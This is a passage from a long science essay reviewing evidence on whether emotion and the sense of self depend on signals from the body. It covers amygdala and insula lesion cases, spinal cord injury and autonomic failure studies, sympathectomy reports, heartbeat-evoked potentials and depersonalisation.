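University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013) reports that SM and two other women with the same kind of damage all panicked after one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation for up to a minute. They gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to tear off their masks. Afterwards they said the experience was completely new to them. Only three of 12 healthy people panicked. With so few patients the difference could be luck, but if all 15 people had been equally likely to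 panic, the six who did would have included all three patients only about 4% of the time.

Beforehand, the pattern was reversed. As the test approached, many of the healthy volunteers began to sweat and their hearts sped up, while the patients waited calmly. People seem to need the amygdala to become afraid of something in the outside world, such as a gas mask, but not to feel terror at a threat from inside the body. The patients' high rate of panic suggests that the amygdala normally restrains this second kind of fear.

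The result fits James's theory, since the women had nothing to fear until their bodies reacted. But carbon dioxide also travels to the brain in the blood, and some brain cells detect it directly. The panic may therefore have begun in the brainstem, at the same time as the gasping or before it, which is closer to what Cannon believed. Either way, the result supports Singer and Damasio's view that feelings such as breathlessness are more basic than ordinary fear. SM had lived for decades without fear, which most people would consider part of being human, yet she could still feel at least one extreme form of it.

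### A man who lost one amygdala

Daniel Böttger, a former neuroscientist, can compare his life before and after losing his right amygdala, which patients such as SM, who fell ill when young, can't easily do. Surgeons removed it in 2024 along with a brain tumour the size of his fist. In an account published on the blog Astral Codex Ten in 2026, he writes that he has felt no visceral fear since, apart from one instant when he fell off stilts. He still notices risks and takes precautions. Before an operation that he calculated had a 6% chance of killing him, he turned down the usual sedative to see whether he would be afraid, and he wasn't. Pain still hurts him, but he doesn't dwell on it, and the depression he had for years has gone.

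Böttger thinks that his personality has changed surprisingly little, and his scores on a standard personality questionnaire are almost the same as before. Many of his friends disagree, and some like him less. He has trouble reading their faces, and he notices that they are frightened and comforts them only when he makes a deliberate effort. His doctors diagnosed him with organic personality disorder, a change of personality caused by brain damage.

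Böttger's questionnaire results are odd. One of the five traits the questionnaire measures, neuroticism, covers the tendency to feel anxious and low, so a man who has lost both his fear and his depression ought to score much lower on it. Perhaps the change was smaller than it seems to him, or perhaps he answers partly from a settled idea of himself, as Roger does. Other people noticed changes in both men that their self-ratings did not show. Roger's amnesia explains this in his case, but Böttger can remember most of his life. He has found notes he wrote about his old spirals of fear, but he can't recall or imagine how they felt.

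Nobody can tell from his case what losing an amygdala does. The surgeons also took the edge of his right hippocampus and a large piece of his temporal cortex, and he now misplaces things and has a poor sense of time. He had radiotherapy and months of chemotherapy. Before the operation he had untreated epilepsy and was taking the maximum dose of an antidepressant, which he later stopped. He suspects that the tumour caused his depression by setting off seizures in the amygdala. If so, removing the tumour might have cured him even if the surgeons had been able to leave the amygdala in place. He had also meditated for decades, and he had just survived cancer, which would improve most people's mood. Unlike SM, he still has his left amygdala.

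Even so, his account usefully describes how someone can lose a whole class of feelings and still regard himself as the same person. He calls the loss a bonus. His friends complain about his traits, much as Gage's friends did, and nobody suggests that the man they knew has died.

### Damasio's reply: feeling begins in the brainstem

Damasio co-wrote the study of Roger's self-awareness and doesn't regard it as a problem for his theory. Since 2010 he has located the basis of the core self mainly in the brainstem. Roger's brainstem is largely undamaged, and he has a core self, as this view predicts.

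Damasio once put less weight on the brainstem. Feinstein and colleagues cite his 2003 book *Looking for Spinoza* as an example of the view that the insula is the brain's most important basis for feeling. Changing a theory to fit the evidence is reasonable, but Roger's case then can't count as a successful prediction of the new version. His case also fits several other theories. His thalamus is mostly intact, and so is his posteromedial cortex, an area on the inner surface towards the back of the brain that is active when people recall their own lives. Philippi and colleagues name this area as another possible basis for his sense of self, and favour the idea that self-awareness arises from several regions working together.

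One piece of independent evidence for the brainstem's role is that damage there often causes loss of consciousness. This is hard to interpret because the clusters of cells that Damasio links to bodily feeling lie close to those that keep the brain awake. To test his theory properly, researchers would need to find a patient who had lost the clusters for bodily feeling but was still awake. If that patient passed Roger's tests, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Such patients may be very rare, since the same part of the brainstem helps control breathing and blood pressure.

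The other evidence comes from animals and children with little or no cortex. *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* points out that a patient without an insula refutes only the theory about the insula, and leaves open whether feeling needs some other part of the cortex. It adds that animals remain emotional after experimenters remove the cortex, as Cannon's furious cats did. Philippi and colleagues cite reports that children with hydranencephaly, who are born with fluid where most of the cortex should be, show basic emotions and signs of a core self.

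These children's cases bear on whether a self can form without an insula, which Roger's case can't show because he fell ill as an adult. His outdated self-image suggests that he still relies partly on a sense of self he formed before his illness, and a child who never had an insula can't have formed a sense of self with one. But the evidence that these children have a core self comes from their behaviour, so it is open to the objection James made about Strümpell's apprentice.

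Damasio's later theory could also become as hard to refute as the somatic marker hypothesis. *The nature of feelings* (Damasio and Carvalho, 2013) holds that feelings have a basis at every level of the nervous system, from single neurons to the cortex. If that is right, a theorist can attribute the remaining feeling in any patient who is alive and awake to whatever tissue is left. Another approach is to study people whose brains are intact but receive few signals from the body.

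## People whose brain receives few signals from the body

Several conditions cut some of the links between the body and an intact or nearly intact brain. They test the body's role more directly than a missing insula does, but each cuts different links.

| Condition | Mainly lost | Mostly kept |
|---|---|---|
| Complete spinal cord injury in the neck | Sensation and movement below the injury, and the brain's control of the sympathetic nerves | The vagus nerve, most hormones, and sensation and movement in the face |
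| Pure autonomic failure | Nerves that adjust the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands | Touch, voluntary movement and most hormones |
| Locked-in syndrome | Nearly all voluntary movement, including speech | Usually sensation, the vagus nerve and hormones |
| Sympathectomy | Sympathetic nerves to one part of the body | Everything else |

### Spinal cord injury and the strength of emotion

The sympathetic nerves leave the spinal cord at the level of the chest and the upper part of the lower back. A complete injury in the neck therefore cuts the brain off from all of them, while an injury at the base of the spine leaves them connected. If feelings depend on bodily arousal, people with neck injuries should have lost the most feeling.

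For *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings* (1966), the psychologist Hohmann, who was paraplegic himself, interviewed 25 American veterans with spinal cord injuries, five at each of five levels of injury. He asked the men to compare a notable emotional experience from before the injury with a similar one since. Most said that their fear and anger had become weaker.

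| Level of injury (five men each) | Fear weaker | Anger weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Neck | 5 (4 greatly) | 5 (2 greatly) |
| Upper chest | 5 (3 greatly) | 5 (1 greatly) |
| Lower chest | 4 (1 greatly) | 4 (2 greatly) |
| Lower back | 4 (none greatly) | 3 (1 greatly) |
| Base of the spine | None | 3 (none greatly) |

One man with a neck injury dropped a lit cigarette in bed where he could hardly reach it. He knew he could have burned to death but didn't feel afraid. He described his anger as "thinking mad, not shaking mad". Another man still shouted and swore at injustice, because otherwise people would take advantage of him, but he said his anger no longer had any heat. Anger of this kind is close to the cold judgement that James expected would remain if rage lost its bodily side.

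Some of the differences have other explanations. Three of the men with the lowest injuries had become more fearful, but the incidents they described were about falling, and two walked with crutches and the third with an artificial leg. Several men thought they controlled their anger better because they had matured, and one had become more cautious because he could no longer defend himself. Half of the men had been injured for 11 years or more, long enough for a person's temper to change even without an injury. The trend for anger is also much less steep than the one for fear.

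Hohmann also found that 23 of the 25 men had become more sentimental, and were quicker to weep or get a lump in the throat at a goodbye or a touching film. James's theory can accommodate some of this, since tears and a tight throat involve nerves that don't pass through the spinal cord, but it doesn't explain why the feeling grew stronger. Hohmann, who had noticed the same change in himself, suggested that the reason might be mild chronic depression or a greater awareness of tender feelings.

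Hohmann's results depend heavily on his interviews. A few years earlier, J. W. McKelligott had interviewed some of the same men and found little change in their emotions. The men told Hohmann that they had misled McKelligott so as not to seem odd, and that Hohmann would understand because he was one of them. Hohmann concluded that the men would tell the truth only to an interviewer they trusted. But if they adjusted their answers to suit McKelligott, they may have done the same for Hohmann, who expected a loss of feeling before he began.

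### Attempts to repeat Hohmann's result

Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991) designed the study in *Spinal cord lesions, peripheral feedback, and intensities of emotional feelings* to avoid these problems. Their interviewers, none of them disabled, had learned about theories on both sides and been told to treat them as equally valid. They visited 37 Dutch patients at home and asked each to describe a frightening event from before the injury and one from after it. The two events had to have similar causes and matter equally to the patient. Hohmann had asked for a notable experience from before the injury but only a comparable one from after it, which could have made the earlier emotions look stronger.

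The patients then marked which statements on a list applied to each event. Some statements were about the body, such as having shaky hands, and others were about thoughts and urges, such as feeling out of control. Among the 23 patients who could recall two suitable events, the average score for bodily fear was 7.6 both before and after injury. The score for mental fear rose from 10.8 to 13.1. For anger, which 32 patients could compare, neither score changed reliably.

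Patients with higher injuries reported fewer bodily sensations of fear, as the anatomy predicts, but the level of injury was not reliably linked to the mental side of their fear. On 18 of 20 scales, the average ratings from all the patients indicated that their emotions had become stronger, quicker, longer or more frequent. The results were similar for the 14 patients with neck injuries.

Bermond and colleagues were surprised that bodily sensations hadn't declined more overall. Some patients described emotional sensations in parts of the body where they could no longer feel touch, much as amputees feel a missing hand. These phantom sensations fit Damasio's idea of an as-if loop. They also mean that a severed spinal cord doesn't necessarily remove the experience of a bodily reaction.

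At the end of the study, the interviewers explained that many theories of emotion give an important role to signals from the body. About a fifth of the patients then changed their minds about how emotional they had become. Bermond and colleagues think this suggests that Hohmann had influenced his patients' answers, but it also makes their own patients' ratings less trustworthy. Memory could have biased their comparison too, because the events before the injury were older and the patients may have forgotten how strong their emotions were.

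Other studies have mixed results, and reviewers don't always agree about what they found. Lowe and Carroll (1985) asked 29 patients to imagine situations that would provoke eight emotions, including guilt and affection, and found no decline in these emotions since injury. Jasnos and Hakmiller (1975) had students judge how aroused 24 patients sounded when describing emotional experiences and reacting to pictures. The neck-injured patients sounded clearly less aroused than the others only when reacting to pictures of attractive women. Bermond and colleagues object that all the neck-injured patients were in hospital, while most of the others were at home. The judges may also have mistaken a lack of bodily description for a lack of emotion.

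Reviewers cite a 1988 study by Chwalisz and colleagues both for and against the claim that spinal injury weakens emotion. Dunn and colleagues list it among studies in which spinal injury reduced the intensity of emotion. Nicotra, Critchley and colleagues (2006), in *Emotional and autonomic consequences of spinal cord injury*, list it among those that found no impairment, but also cite it as evidence that feelings vary with how strongly a person perceives bodily responses. Those two readings are compatible if sensing the body can amplify an emotion without being necessary for it.

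*The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution* (2022) is closer to Hohmann's view. It cites research in which people with complete spinal injuries between the lower neck and upper chest felt their heartbeat less clearly and reported less intense emotions. According to *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016), an experiment by Pistoia and colleagues found a narrower difference. People with complete spinal injuries recognised emotions in faces normally but had difficulty judging their own reactions to frightening and angry scenes.

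There is better evidence that people with spinal cord injuries lose the bodily sensations of emotion than that they lose emotion itself. A person with a high spinal cord injury may well no longer feel the pounding and shaking that used to come with fear, and some people will describe that as feeling less afraid. Others, asked in a different way, will say they are at least as afraid as before. Bermond and colleagues found no large decreases across all emotions, which would have been hard to miss.

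### An undamaged brain that responds differently

Brain scans give some information that doesn't depend on patients' memories. Nicotra and colleagues showed angry faces to seven people with spinal cord damage and seven healthy people. One face came with a painful electric shock to the upper arm half the time, and another never did. Both groups could say which face came with the shock.

The healthy people's hearts slowed slightly when they saw the dangerous face, even if no shock followed. Only one of the seven patients showed this response, although the patients' hearts did slow when they received a shock. The vagus nerve carries the signal that slows the heart, so spinal cord damage can't easily explain the difference. When they saw the dangerous face, the patients also had less activity than the healthy people in the vmPFC, and more in the anterior cingulate cortex and the periaqueductal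 grey of the brainstem.

Nicotra and colleagues suggest that the brain's pain system had become more sensitive after the injury, and that lower activity in part of the cingulate cortex might make some patients vulnerable to low mood. The study had only seven patients, some with incomplete injuries, so the exact pattern may not replicate. A scan also can't show whether the patients felt less afraid. But the study raises the possibility that losing signals from the body gradually changes how the brain handles threats. Comparing patients' emotional memories could miss such a change.

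### Gambling and personality after spinal injury

The somatic marker hypothesis suggests that people with a severed spinal cord should take more risks. In *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, North and O'Carroll (2001) gave the Iowa Gambling Task to 20 people with a complete injury at the sixth vertebra of the neck and 20 healthy people of similar age, sex and education. The groups didn't differ reliably in which decks they chose or how much money they ended up with.

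North and O'Carroll didn't reject the hypothesis. They pointed out that signals could still reach the brain through the vagus and other nerves of the head, or through hormones, and that these might matter more than the spinal route. The patients might also have learned to rely on the as-if loop. Dunn and colleagues suggest testing people soon after the injury, before they adapt, or scanning their brains during the game to see whether areas that represent the body are unusually active.

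One result points the other way. In 1998, Bechara and colleagues reported that 20 people with peripheral neuropathy, a disease of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, did slightly worse than healthy people at the game. Dunn and colleagues note that Bechara's group had published this only as a conference abstract, with too little detail to judge the methods.

Personality has received less attention. *Does spinal cord injury affect personality?* (2001) compared 11 people with spinal cord injuries with their uninjured identical twins. The pairs showed no significant differences on a standard personality questionnaire. Comparing patients with their twins is better than comparing them with strangers, because people who enjoy risks are more likely to injure their spines. mingyuan and Tyre (2021), in *Neurocryopreservation vs whole-body preservation*, a guide for people considering cryonics,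 cite the study for this reason but warn that the sample was small.

A study of 11 pairs can reliably detect only differences about as large as the gap between an average person and someone in the top sixth of the population, or larger. The questionnaire also relied on people's descriptions of themselves, which can stay the same when relatives or friends see a change, as they did for Roger and Böttger. Still, if the spinal cord held much of what makes a person shy or conscientious, cutting it should have produced differences that even a small study could find.

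The core self also seems to survive when the spinal cord is severed at the top of the neck. *Synchrony in neural and visceral systems*, a theoretical paper from 2026, argues that bodily rhythms are part of the basis of consciousness, yet accepts that a person with this injury remains fully aware. It proposes that the injury changes the content of consciousness, such as how the person represents the body, but leaves the first-person point of view intact. This shows that a person can lose all sensation below the neck that travels through the cord and still be a subject. It doesn't refute Damasio's claim that a self needs some bodily feeling, because the vagus nerve still carries signals from the body to the brain.

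### Pure autonomic failure

Pure autonomic failure is a rare disease in which the autonomic nerves outside the brain and spinal cord stop working, usually from middle age onwards. The main symptom is a sharp fall in blood pressure on standing, which can cause fainting. Patients can still move and feel touch normally, but their hearts, blood vessels and sweat glands no longer respond properly to danger or effort, so the brain receives few signals about such responses.

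In 2001, Hugo Critchley, Christopher Mathias and Raymond Dolan used scans to study how receiving few signals from the body affects the brain. They started from Damasio's idea that the brain maps the body in layers. Compared with healthy people, the patients showed different activity in the upper brainstem whatever they were doing. Differences in the cingulate cortex and the medial parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, depended on the task. The patients also had subtle impairments in their emotional responses. The scans support the idea that different levels of the brain track the body in different ways, but don't show that any of these levels produces the self.

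Heims and colleagues (2004), in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback*, then looked at how such patients make decisions and deal with other people. The patients did as well as healthy people at the Iowa Gambling Task, at recognising facial expressions, and at working out what other people were thinking. They did worse only on a test that involved attributing emotions, which Heims and colleagues thought might depend more on the patients' own feelings. No particular emotion accounted for the difference, and the researchers said the result needed confirmation.

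People with pure autonomic failure have lost the response that Damasio's group used as a sign of somatic markers, which is sweating before choosing a bad card. If good choices required that sweating, or the sensation of it, these patients should have kept losing money in the card game. Instead, the six patients chose from the good decks even more often than the healthy people did, which makes a large deficit unlikely. Dunn and colleagues say this means the small sample can't be hiding a deficit, but that is slightly too strong, because healthy people vary so much at this game that six patients could do well by luck.

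The as-if loop is again the obvious reply. Heims and colleagues suggest that people who fall ill late in life can rely on established habits, supported by the brain's own representations of bodily states. They also point out that these people still receive signals from their muscles. Dunn and colleagues find the first explanation less convincing because Critchley and others later scanned 15 patients and found less grey matter in the insula and anterior cingulate cortex, areas the as-if loop is supposed to use. But an insula with less grey matter may still work well enough, and the scans don't show that patients can no longer imagine bodily states.

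Bechara proposed in 2004 that people use the body loop when outcomes are uncertain and the as-if loop when they are predictable. This makes the results harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. The card game was meant to have uncertain outcomes, so on this view both the spinal patients and those with autonomic failure should have had trouble with it. Dunn and colleagues add that the proposal doesn't explain why uncertainty should require the body loop.

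The disease may not always stay outside the brain. Koay, Vichayanrat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Autonomic Biomarkers Predict Phenoconversion in Pure Autonomic Failure*, report that about a third of people first diagnosed with pure autonomic failure later develop a disease of the central nervous system, such as Parkinson's disease or dementia with Lewy bodies. *Cardiac 18F-Dopamine Positron Emission Tomography Predicts the Type of Phenoconversion* reports that 25 patients in a group of 74 had done so within four years. Early brain disease might therefore explain a patient's difficulty with emotions, and low blood pressure can also affect thinking. Neither problem would improve a patient's card choices, so the normal scores are easier to interpret than the poor ones.

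### Locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, usually after a stroke in the front part of the pons, a section of the brainstem. Many can communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. The damage interrupts commands from the brain to the muscles but often leaves sensation intact. The condition therefore provides much better evidence about losing the ability to act through the body than about losing signals from it.

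In *The Feeling of What Happens*, Damasio finds these patients less terrified than one would expect. He suggests this is because the brain can't tense the muscles or change facial expressions, so an important part of the body loop is missing. That is possible, but the patients may also be calm because they have adapted to their condition. The vagus nerve and hormones can still carry many emotional signals between the brain and the body.

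In a survey published in 2011, Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues asked members of a French association for people with locked-in syndrome about their well-being. Of the 65 patients whose answers they could use, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. Those who had lived with the condition longer were more likely to be happy. Some patients were anxious, especially the unhappy ones, so paralysis clearly doesn't abolish distress. Only 91 of the 168 people invited replied, and the most miserable may have been less willing to take part, so the proportion who are happy may be lower among patients in general.

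In 2012 Marie-Christine Nizzi and colleagues asked 44 paralysed patients and 20 healthy medical professionals about identity. The patients' sense of personal identity was related to how they thought of their bodies and how meaningful they found their lives. The researchers concluded that the body remains an important part of who these patients feel they are, and that caregivers are poor at predicting what the patients' lives are like.

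The finding about the body gives some support to the view that people's particular bodies matter to them. A patient can think of his motionless arm as part of himself in a way he would not think of a wheelchair. But his arm is still attached and he can probably feel it, so we can't infer from his answers how he would regard a replacement. Mood could also explain the relationship between identity and meaning, since a depressed person may answer questions about both more bleakly.

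### Cutting the sympathetic nerves

In a sympathectomy, surgeons cut, clamp or remove part of the chain of sympathetic nerves beside the spine, most often to stop severe sweating of the hands. The operation leaves the brain, the spinal cord and the vagus nerve intact. Because it doesn't paralyze patients, studying them should be the easiest way to separate any effect of losing sympathetic nerves on a person's character from the effects of paralysis.

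One reader of the cryonics guide by mingyuan and Tyre thought that losing signals from the body does alter character, and pointed them to a patient's post on the EA Forum, an online discussion site. The patient, then 27, had had operations on the nerves in his chest and lower back. He described losing almost all pleasure, including in learning, friendship, music and sex. He said he could no longer cry and had lost much of his fear, his anger and his ability to love. His memory and concentration had worsened, he spent most of the day in bed, and he felt that he no longer had a personality. The worst period was the two or three years of continuous suffering that followed the second operation.

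There is no reason to doubt that he suffers as he says. He knows what he has lost better than a doctor who asks only whether his hands are dry. He also describes something that most research on spinal injury has neglected. Researchers asked mainly about fear, anger and grief, and much less about whether people still enjoyed a book or a meal.

We can't conclude that the missing nerves caused all these changes, because nobody tested his mood, memory or personality before the operations. Severe fatigue, long-lasting pain and depression, whatever their cause, can also take away pleasure and make thinking difficult. Some of his physical symptoms, such as overheating, plausibly came from the surgery, because the sympathetic nerves control sweating. Overheating might then have contributed to his exhaustion and, indirectly, to the changes in his mind. In that case, the operation would be responsible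 for much of his suffering, but this wouldn't show that part of his personality had been in the nerves.

Clinical follow-up studies report much better results, but they mostly measure things other than emotion. In 1994, Friedrich Herbst and colleagues in Vienna reported on 270 people who had had the operation for sweating of the arms and hands, on average about 15 years earlier. The sweating had rarely returned, but about two-thirds had begun to sweat heavily elsewhere, and half sweated when they ate. Nearly all the patients had been satisfied at first, but by the follow-up only two-thirds were fully satisfied, and another quarter were partly satisfied. Patients' satisfaction gives some information about their lives as a whole, but it is a poor measure of whether they can still fall in love or enjoy music.

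These studies make it unlikely that most patients lose their emotions, since people who had lost them would hardly call themselves satisfied. The studies can't rule out severe effects in a small minority. Members of online groups for people harmed by the surgery report similar experiences, but satisfied patients have little reason to join, so the groups can't show how common these experiences are.

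Some evidence also suggests that cutting these nerves reduces unpleasant sensations. *Synergistic application of cardiac sympathetic decentralization and comprehensive psychiatric treatment* describes two people with dangerous heart rhythms and anxiety whose doctors cut sympathetic nerves to the heart. One later recalled fewer frightening palpitations, and both patients' emotional experience changed. But both also received psychiatric treatment, and a steadier heartbeat could itself have given them less to worry about. The researchers therefore leave for further study whether the emotional changes are linked to sensing the heart.

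Evidence from people with spinal injuries or autonomic failure makes the patient's explanation less likely, but doesn't refute it. A complete neck injury cuts the brain off from far more of the sympathetic system than his operations did, yet most people with such injuries don't report losing all pleasure. The comparison is imperfect because the nerves beside the spine survive a neck injury and can still respond to reflexes in the cord. Pure autonomic failure is a closer comparison in this respect, since it affects those nerves. Heims and colleagues found no general collapse of social understanding or judgement in patients with this condition, but they studied only a few and didn't test whether life still gave them pleasure.

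### The signals that remain

None of these conditions blocks every signal from the body to the brain. Someone with a severed spinal cord still receives signals through the vagus nerve and the blood, and someone with pure autonomic failure can still feel a clenched jaw or an empty stomach. When one route fails, another may be enough. Roger, for example, seemed to feel his heartbeat through his skin. Losing every route at once could therefore have a much larger effect than the separate losses suggest.

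Nearly all of these patients also had years of normal signals before their injury or illness. The youngest person in the study by Bermond and colleagues was injured at 17, and pure autonomic failure usually begins in middle age. By then the brain has learned what fear feels like in the body and may be able to reproduce some of that feeling from memory. A person who had never received these signals might have much more trouble developing emotions or a sense of self, but none of the studies tested such a person.

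Most of the spinal patients had lived with their injuries for years before anyone tested them, so the results are better evidence of how people manage in the long run than of how they manage in the first weeks. Of all the cases so far, Sherrington's dogs came closest to complete disconnection, but he could observe only their behavior.

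## Experiments on heartbeats and other bodily signals

Patients who lose signals from the body usually lose them permanently, and their brains may adapt. In healthy people, researchers can track these signals second by second and look for changes in perception or thought. Most of this work uses the heartbeat, because it is easy to time and people can't control it directly.

### Averaging the brain's response to a heartbeat

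A small change in the brain's electrical activity, called the heartbeat-evoked potential, follows each heartbeat. It is much too small to see in a raw recording, so researchers record the heart at the same time and mark each R peak, the sharp electrical spike just before the main chambers contract. They then cut the brain recording into pieces, typically from 0.2 seconds before each peak to 0.6 seconds after it, and average the pieces. Activity unrelated to the heart goes up in some pieces and down in others, so most of it cancels out, leaving the activity that occurs at the same moment after every beat.

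The heart's own electrical field also reaches the scalp at the same moment after every beat, so averaging preserves it along with the brain's response. Virjee, Kandasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Review of methods to derive the heartbeat-evoked potential*, put the brain's response at about 1 to 5 microvolts, while the heart's field can reach about 10 in either direction. The field varies with posture, breathing and heart rate, so comparing two conditions may not cancel it out. If people's hearts beat differently when they think about themselves, a difference that seems to come from the brain may come from the heart.

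Software can remove much of this artefact, but 45% of the 199 scalp-electrode studies that Virjee and colleagues examined didn't report correcting for it. Across all 199 studies and another eight that used magnetic recordings, they found 200 different combinations of settings, such as which part of the response to measure. With so many options, a researcher could easily settle on one that happens to produce a result. The response is real, since electrodes inside the brain also detect it. Al Awadhi and colleagues suggest monitoring it during brain surgery to protect the patient's sense of self, but this seems premature while researchers still disagree about how to measure it.

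### Perceiving a faint stimulus and thinking about oneself

*The Mind From Within* (Monti and Aglioti, 2026) describes an experiment in which people looked for a faint striped pattern. The brain's responses to heartbeats just before the pattern appeared predicted whether they would see it. In another experiment, these responses predicted whether people would hear their own name in noise. The results fit a theory, similar to Damasio's, that signals from the organs help make an experience belong to somebody.

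*Heart–brain interactions shape somatosensory perception and evoked potentials* reports that people were less likely to say they had felt a faint touch when their brain had just responded more strongly to a heartbeat. They seemed to have become more reluctant to report feeling something. This result fits less well with the idea that the brain's response to the heartbeat helps to make an experience one's own, because a larger response should then have made the touch easier to notice. The response may instead reflect how far attention has turned towards the inside of the body.

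Babo-Rebelo and her team studied thoughts about oneself by recording the brain's magnetic field while people let their minds wander. In one area towards the back of the brain, the response to heartbeats varied with how much the person featured in the thought as "I", the one acting or perceiving, while in the vmPFC it varied with how much the person was thinking about "me". Babo-Rebelo, Wolpert and colleagues (2016), in *Is the cardiac monitoring function related to the self*, found the same pattern in two patients with electrodes inside their brains. Such electrodes pick up less of the heart's electrical field, but two patients is a very small sample.

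In *Neural responses to heartbeats distinguish self from other during imagination* (Babo-Rebelo, Buot and Tallon-Baudry, 2019), 23 people imagined either themselves or a friend in various scenes, and their neural responses to heartbeats differed between the two. But they imagined themselves from a first-person perspective and the friend from a third-person perspective, so the difference might come from the perspective rather than from who was imagined.

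Emotion is another possible explanation, because thoughts about oneself probably stir more emotion than most. *Neural sensitivity to the heartbeat is modulated by fluctuations in affective arousal* (Braun, Shareef-Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) found that the brain's response to the heartbeat changed with how aroused 51 adults felt as their minds wandered. Camara and colleagues warn that some apparent effects of emotion may reflect bodily arousal rather than the brain's sensing of the body.

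Monti and Aglioti review an experiment relevant to the patients who made bad decisions. People chose which of two films they preferred, or which title was printed in higher contrast. The vmPFC responded more strongly to heartbeats when they chose by preference, and the more closely these responses were linked to later activity there, the more consistent the person's choices were. This fits with the unstable preferences of patients with vmPFC damage. But the finding is a correlation in healthy people, so it can't show that anyone needs these responses to know which film they prefer.

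### Faces and bodies that flash in time with the heart

When an experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand at the same time, many people begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. In later versions, a virtual hand or body flashes in time with the person's heart. Two early experiments of this kind found that people identified more with the image when the flashes matched their heartbeat than when they didn't.

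Camara and colleagues report a similar finding for faces. People watched a picture that blended their own face with someone else's and pulsed in time with their heartbeat. They identified more with the other face, and their brain's response to heartbeats changed.

Porciello, Daum and colleagues (2016), in *Not That Heart-Stopping After All*, looked for such an effect three times and didn't find it. In the first two experiments, 32 and then 18 women watched blended faces flash for eight seconds, either in time with their heartbeat or somewhat faster or slower, and rated how much of themselves they saw in the faces. The third tested 25 women with two minutes of flashing and a much larger mismatch. The data were about five times as likely under "no effect" as under "some effect" in the first experiment, four times in the second and three times in the third. This is moderate evidence for no effect,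 and the researchers had planned to stop the last two experiments once the ratio passed roughly three.

Porciello and colleagues suggest that people recognise their faces mainly by sight, while the feeling of having a body draws on several senses. That might explain why the heartbeat affected hands and bodies but not faces, though it doesn't explain the positive result with faces. They also mention a failed attempt to repeat the whole-body illusion. The brain recordings don't match closely. *Brain State Relays Self-Processing and Heartbeat-Evoked Cortical Responses* places the change during the body illusion over the front and middle of the scalp, and the change during the face illusion further back on the right.

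Even the positive results are modest. People who see slightly more of themselves in a blended photograph still know who they are. The heartbeat also has a weaker effect than touch in comparable experiments, so it seems to be one of several cues that people use to tell which body is theirs. The illusions may be mildly encouraging for someone who expects to wake in a new body, since they suggest that people can start to accept an unfamiliar body within minutes if what they see matches what they feel.

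### What heartbeat-counting scores measure

Researchers often report that these illusions, and many other effects, depend on how well a person senses their heartbeat. The usual test asks people to count their heartbeats over a short period without taking their pulse:

accuracy = 1 − (difference between actual and reported beats ÷ actual beats)

Someone who feels no heartbeats can still score well by guessing. If her heart beats 70 times in a minute and she guesses 65 because she knows roughly how fast hearts beat, she scores 0.93. The women in the face experiments averaged 0.64. *Heartbeat perception is causally linked to frontal delta oscillations* reports that scores are also related to how well people count things they see.

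This makes some findings hard to interpret. Monti and Aglioti cite a study in which financial traders counted their heartbeats more accurately than other people, and the more accurate traders made more money. Bodily feeling might be linked to good decisions, as Damasio would expect, or successful traders might just be good at estimating numbers.

In a second test, people hear tones either shortly after each heartbeat or about 0.3 seconds later than that, and judge whether the tones are in time with their heart. The test relies on everyone feeling the beat at about the same moment. Adams, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences in Heartbeat‐Tone Synchronicity Judgments*, checked this with 381 people, who turned a dial until the tones seemed to match their heartbeat. Only 55 (14%) were consistent enough to show that they could feel it. Of the 43 who felt it at a steady delay,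 between 54% and 98% felt it at a moment that matched neither set of tones, depending on how precisely people can judge timing. The two-choice test could therefore wrongly classify many people as unable to feel their heartbeats.

If most people can't reliably feel their heartbeat at rest, their sense of self can hardly come from consciously feeling it. Damasio and others could reply that the brain uses the heart's signals unconsciously, or that people rely on other feelings, such as warmth or breathing.

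### Depersonalisation

People with depersonalisation feel emotionally numb and detached from their bodies, actions and feelings, as if they were watching themselves from outside, though they know they haven't really left their bodies. Saini, Ponzo and colleagues (2022), in *Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals*, cite an estimate that 74% of people have a mild, passing episode at some time, often from stress or tiredness. The lasting disorder affects about 1%. It may be the closest condition in ordinary psychiatry to a self without bodily feeling.

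Saini and colleagues think that the brain suppresses signals from the body when they are alarming and the person sees no way to escape. In their computer simulation, the heart rate rose sharply although nothing outside looked dangerous. The simulated brain then treated signals from the heart as unreliable and ignored them, and after many episodes it did so at lower heart rates. The simulation shows that the idea is coherent, but it didn't use data from patients. Scans provide some support, because patients' insulas responded less to emotional pictures. In small trials, symptoms also eased briefly after magnetic stimulation reduced activity in the outer frontal cortex, which may suppress the insula.

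In *Striking Discrepancy of Anomalous Body Experiences with Normal Interoceptive Accuracy*, Michal, Reuchlein and colleagues (2014) expected 24 patients to sense their heartbeats less well than 26 healthy people. The patients averaged 0.69 on the counting test and the healthy people 0.71, and the two groups didn't differ reliably on the tone test either. The patients also said they could feel body parts such as their toes and shoulders about as clearly as the healthy people did. If the tests can be trusted, an earlier diagnosis of low bodily sensitivity would have been wrong for most of these patients, but both tests have the faults described above. *How Do You Feel when You Can't Feel Your Body?* describes a single patient who did worse than healthy people.

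Brain responses to heartbeats don't depend on guessing, but they haven't settled the question. *Heartbeat-evoked potentials reveal interoceptive dysfunction in clinical disorders* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists two studies that found no difference between patients and healthy people. Monti and Aglioti consider the evidence mixed, though they lean towards a link between depersonalisation and poor processing of signals from the heart.

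People with depersonalisation may receive bodily signals in the brain normally and still not feel that the signals are their own. In *Examining the association between depersonalisation traits and the bodily self*, people without a diagnosis who had more depersonalisation experiences trusted their bodily sensations less but noticed them about as often as others did. On this account, depersonalisation weakens the sense of owning one's body, which is one part of the core self. A subject of experience remains, because the patient is distressed by the change and asks a doctor for help.

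### Mice with light-controlled hearts

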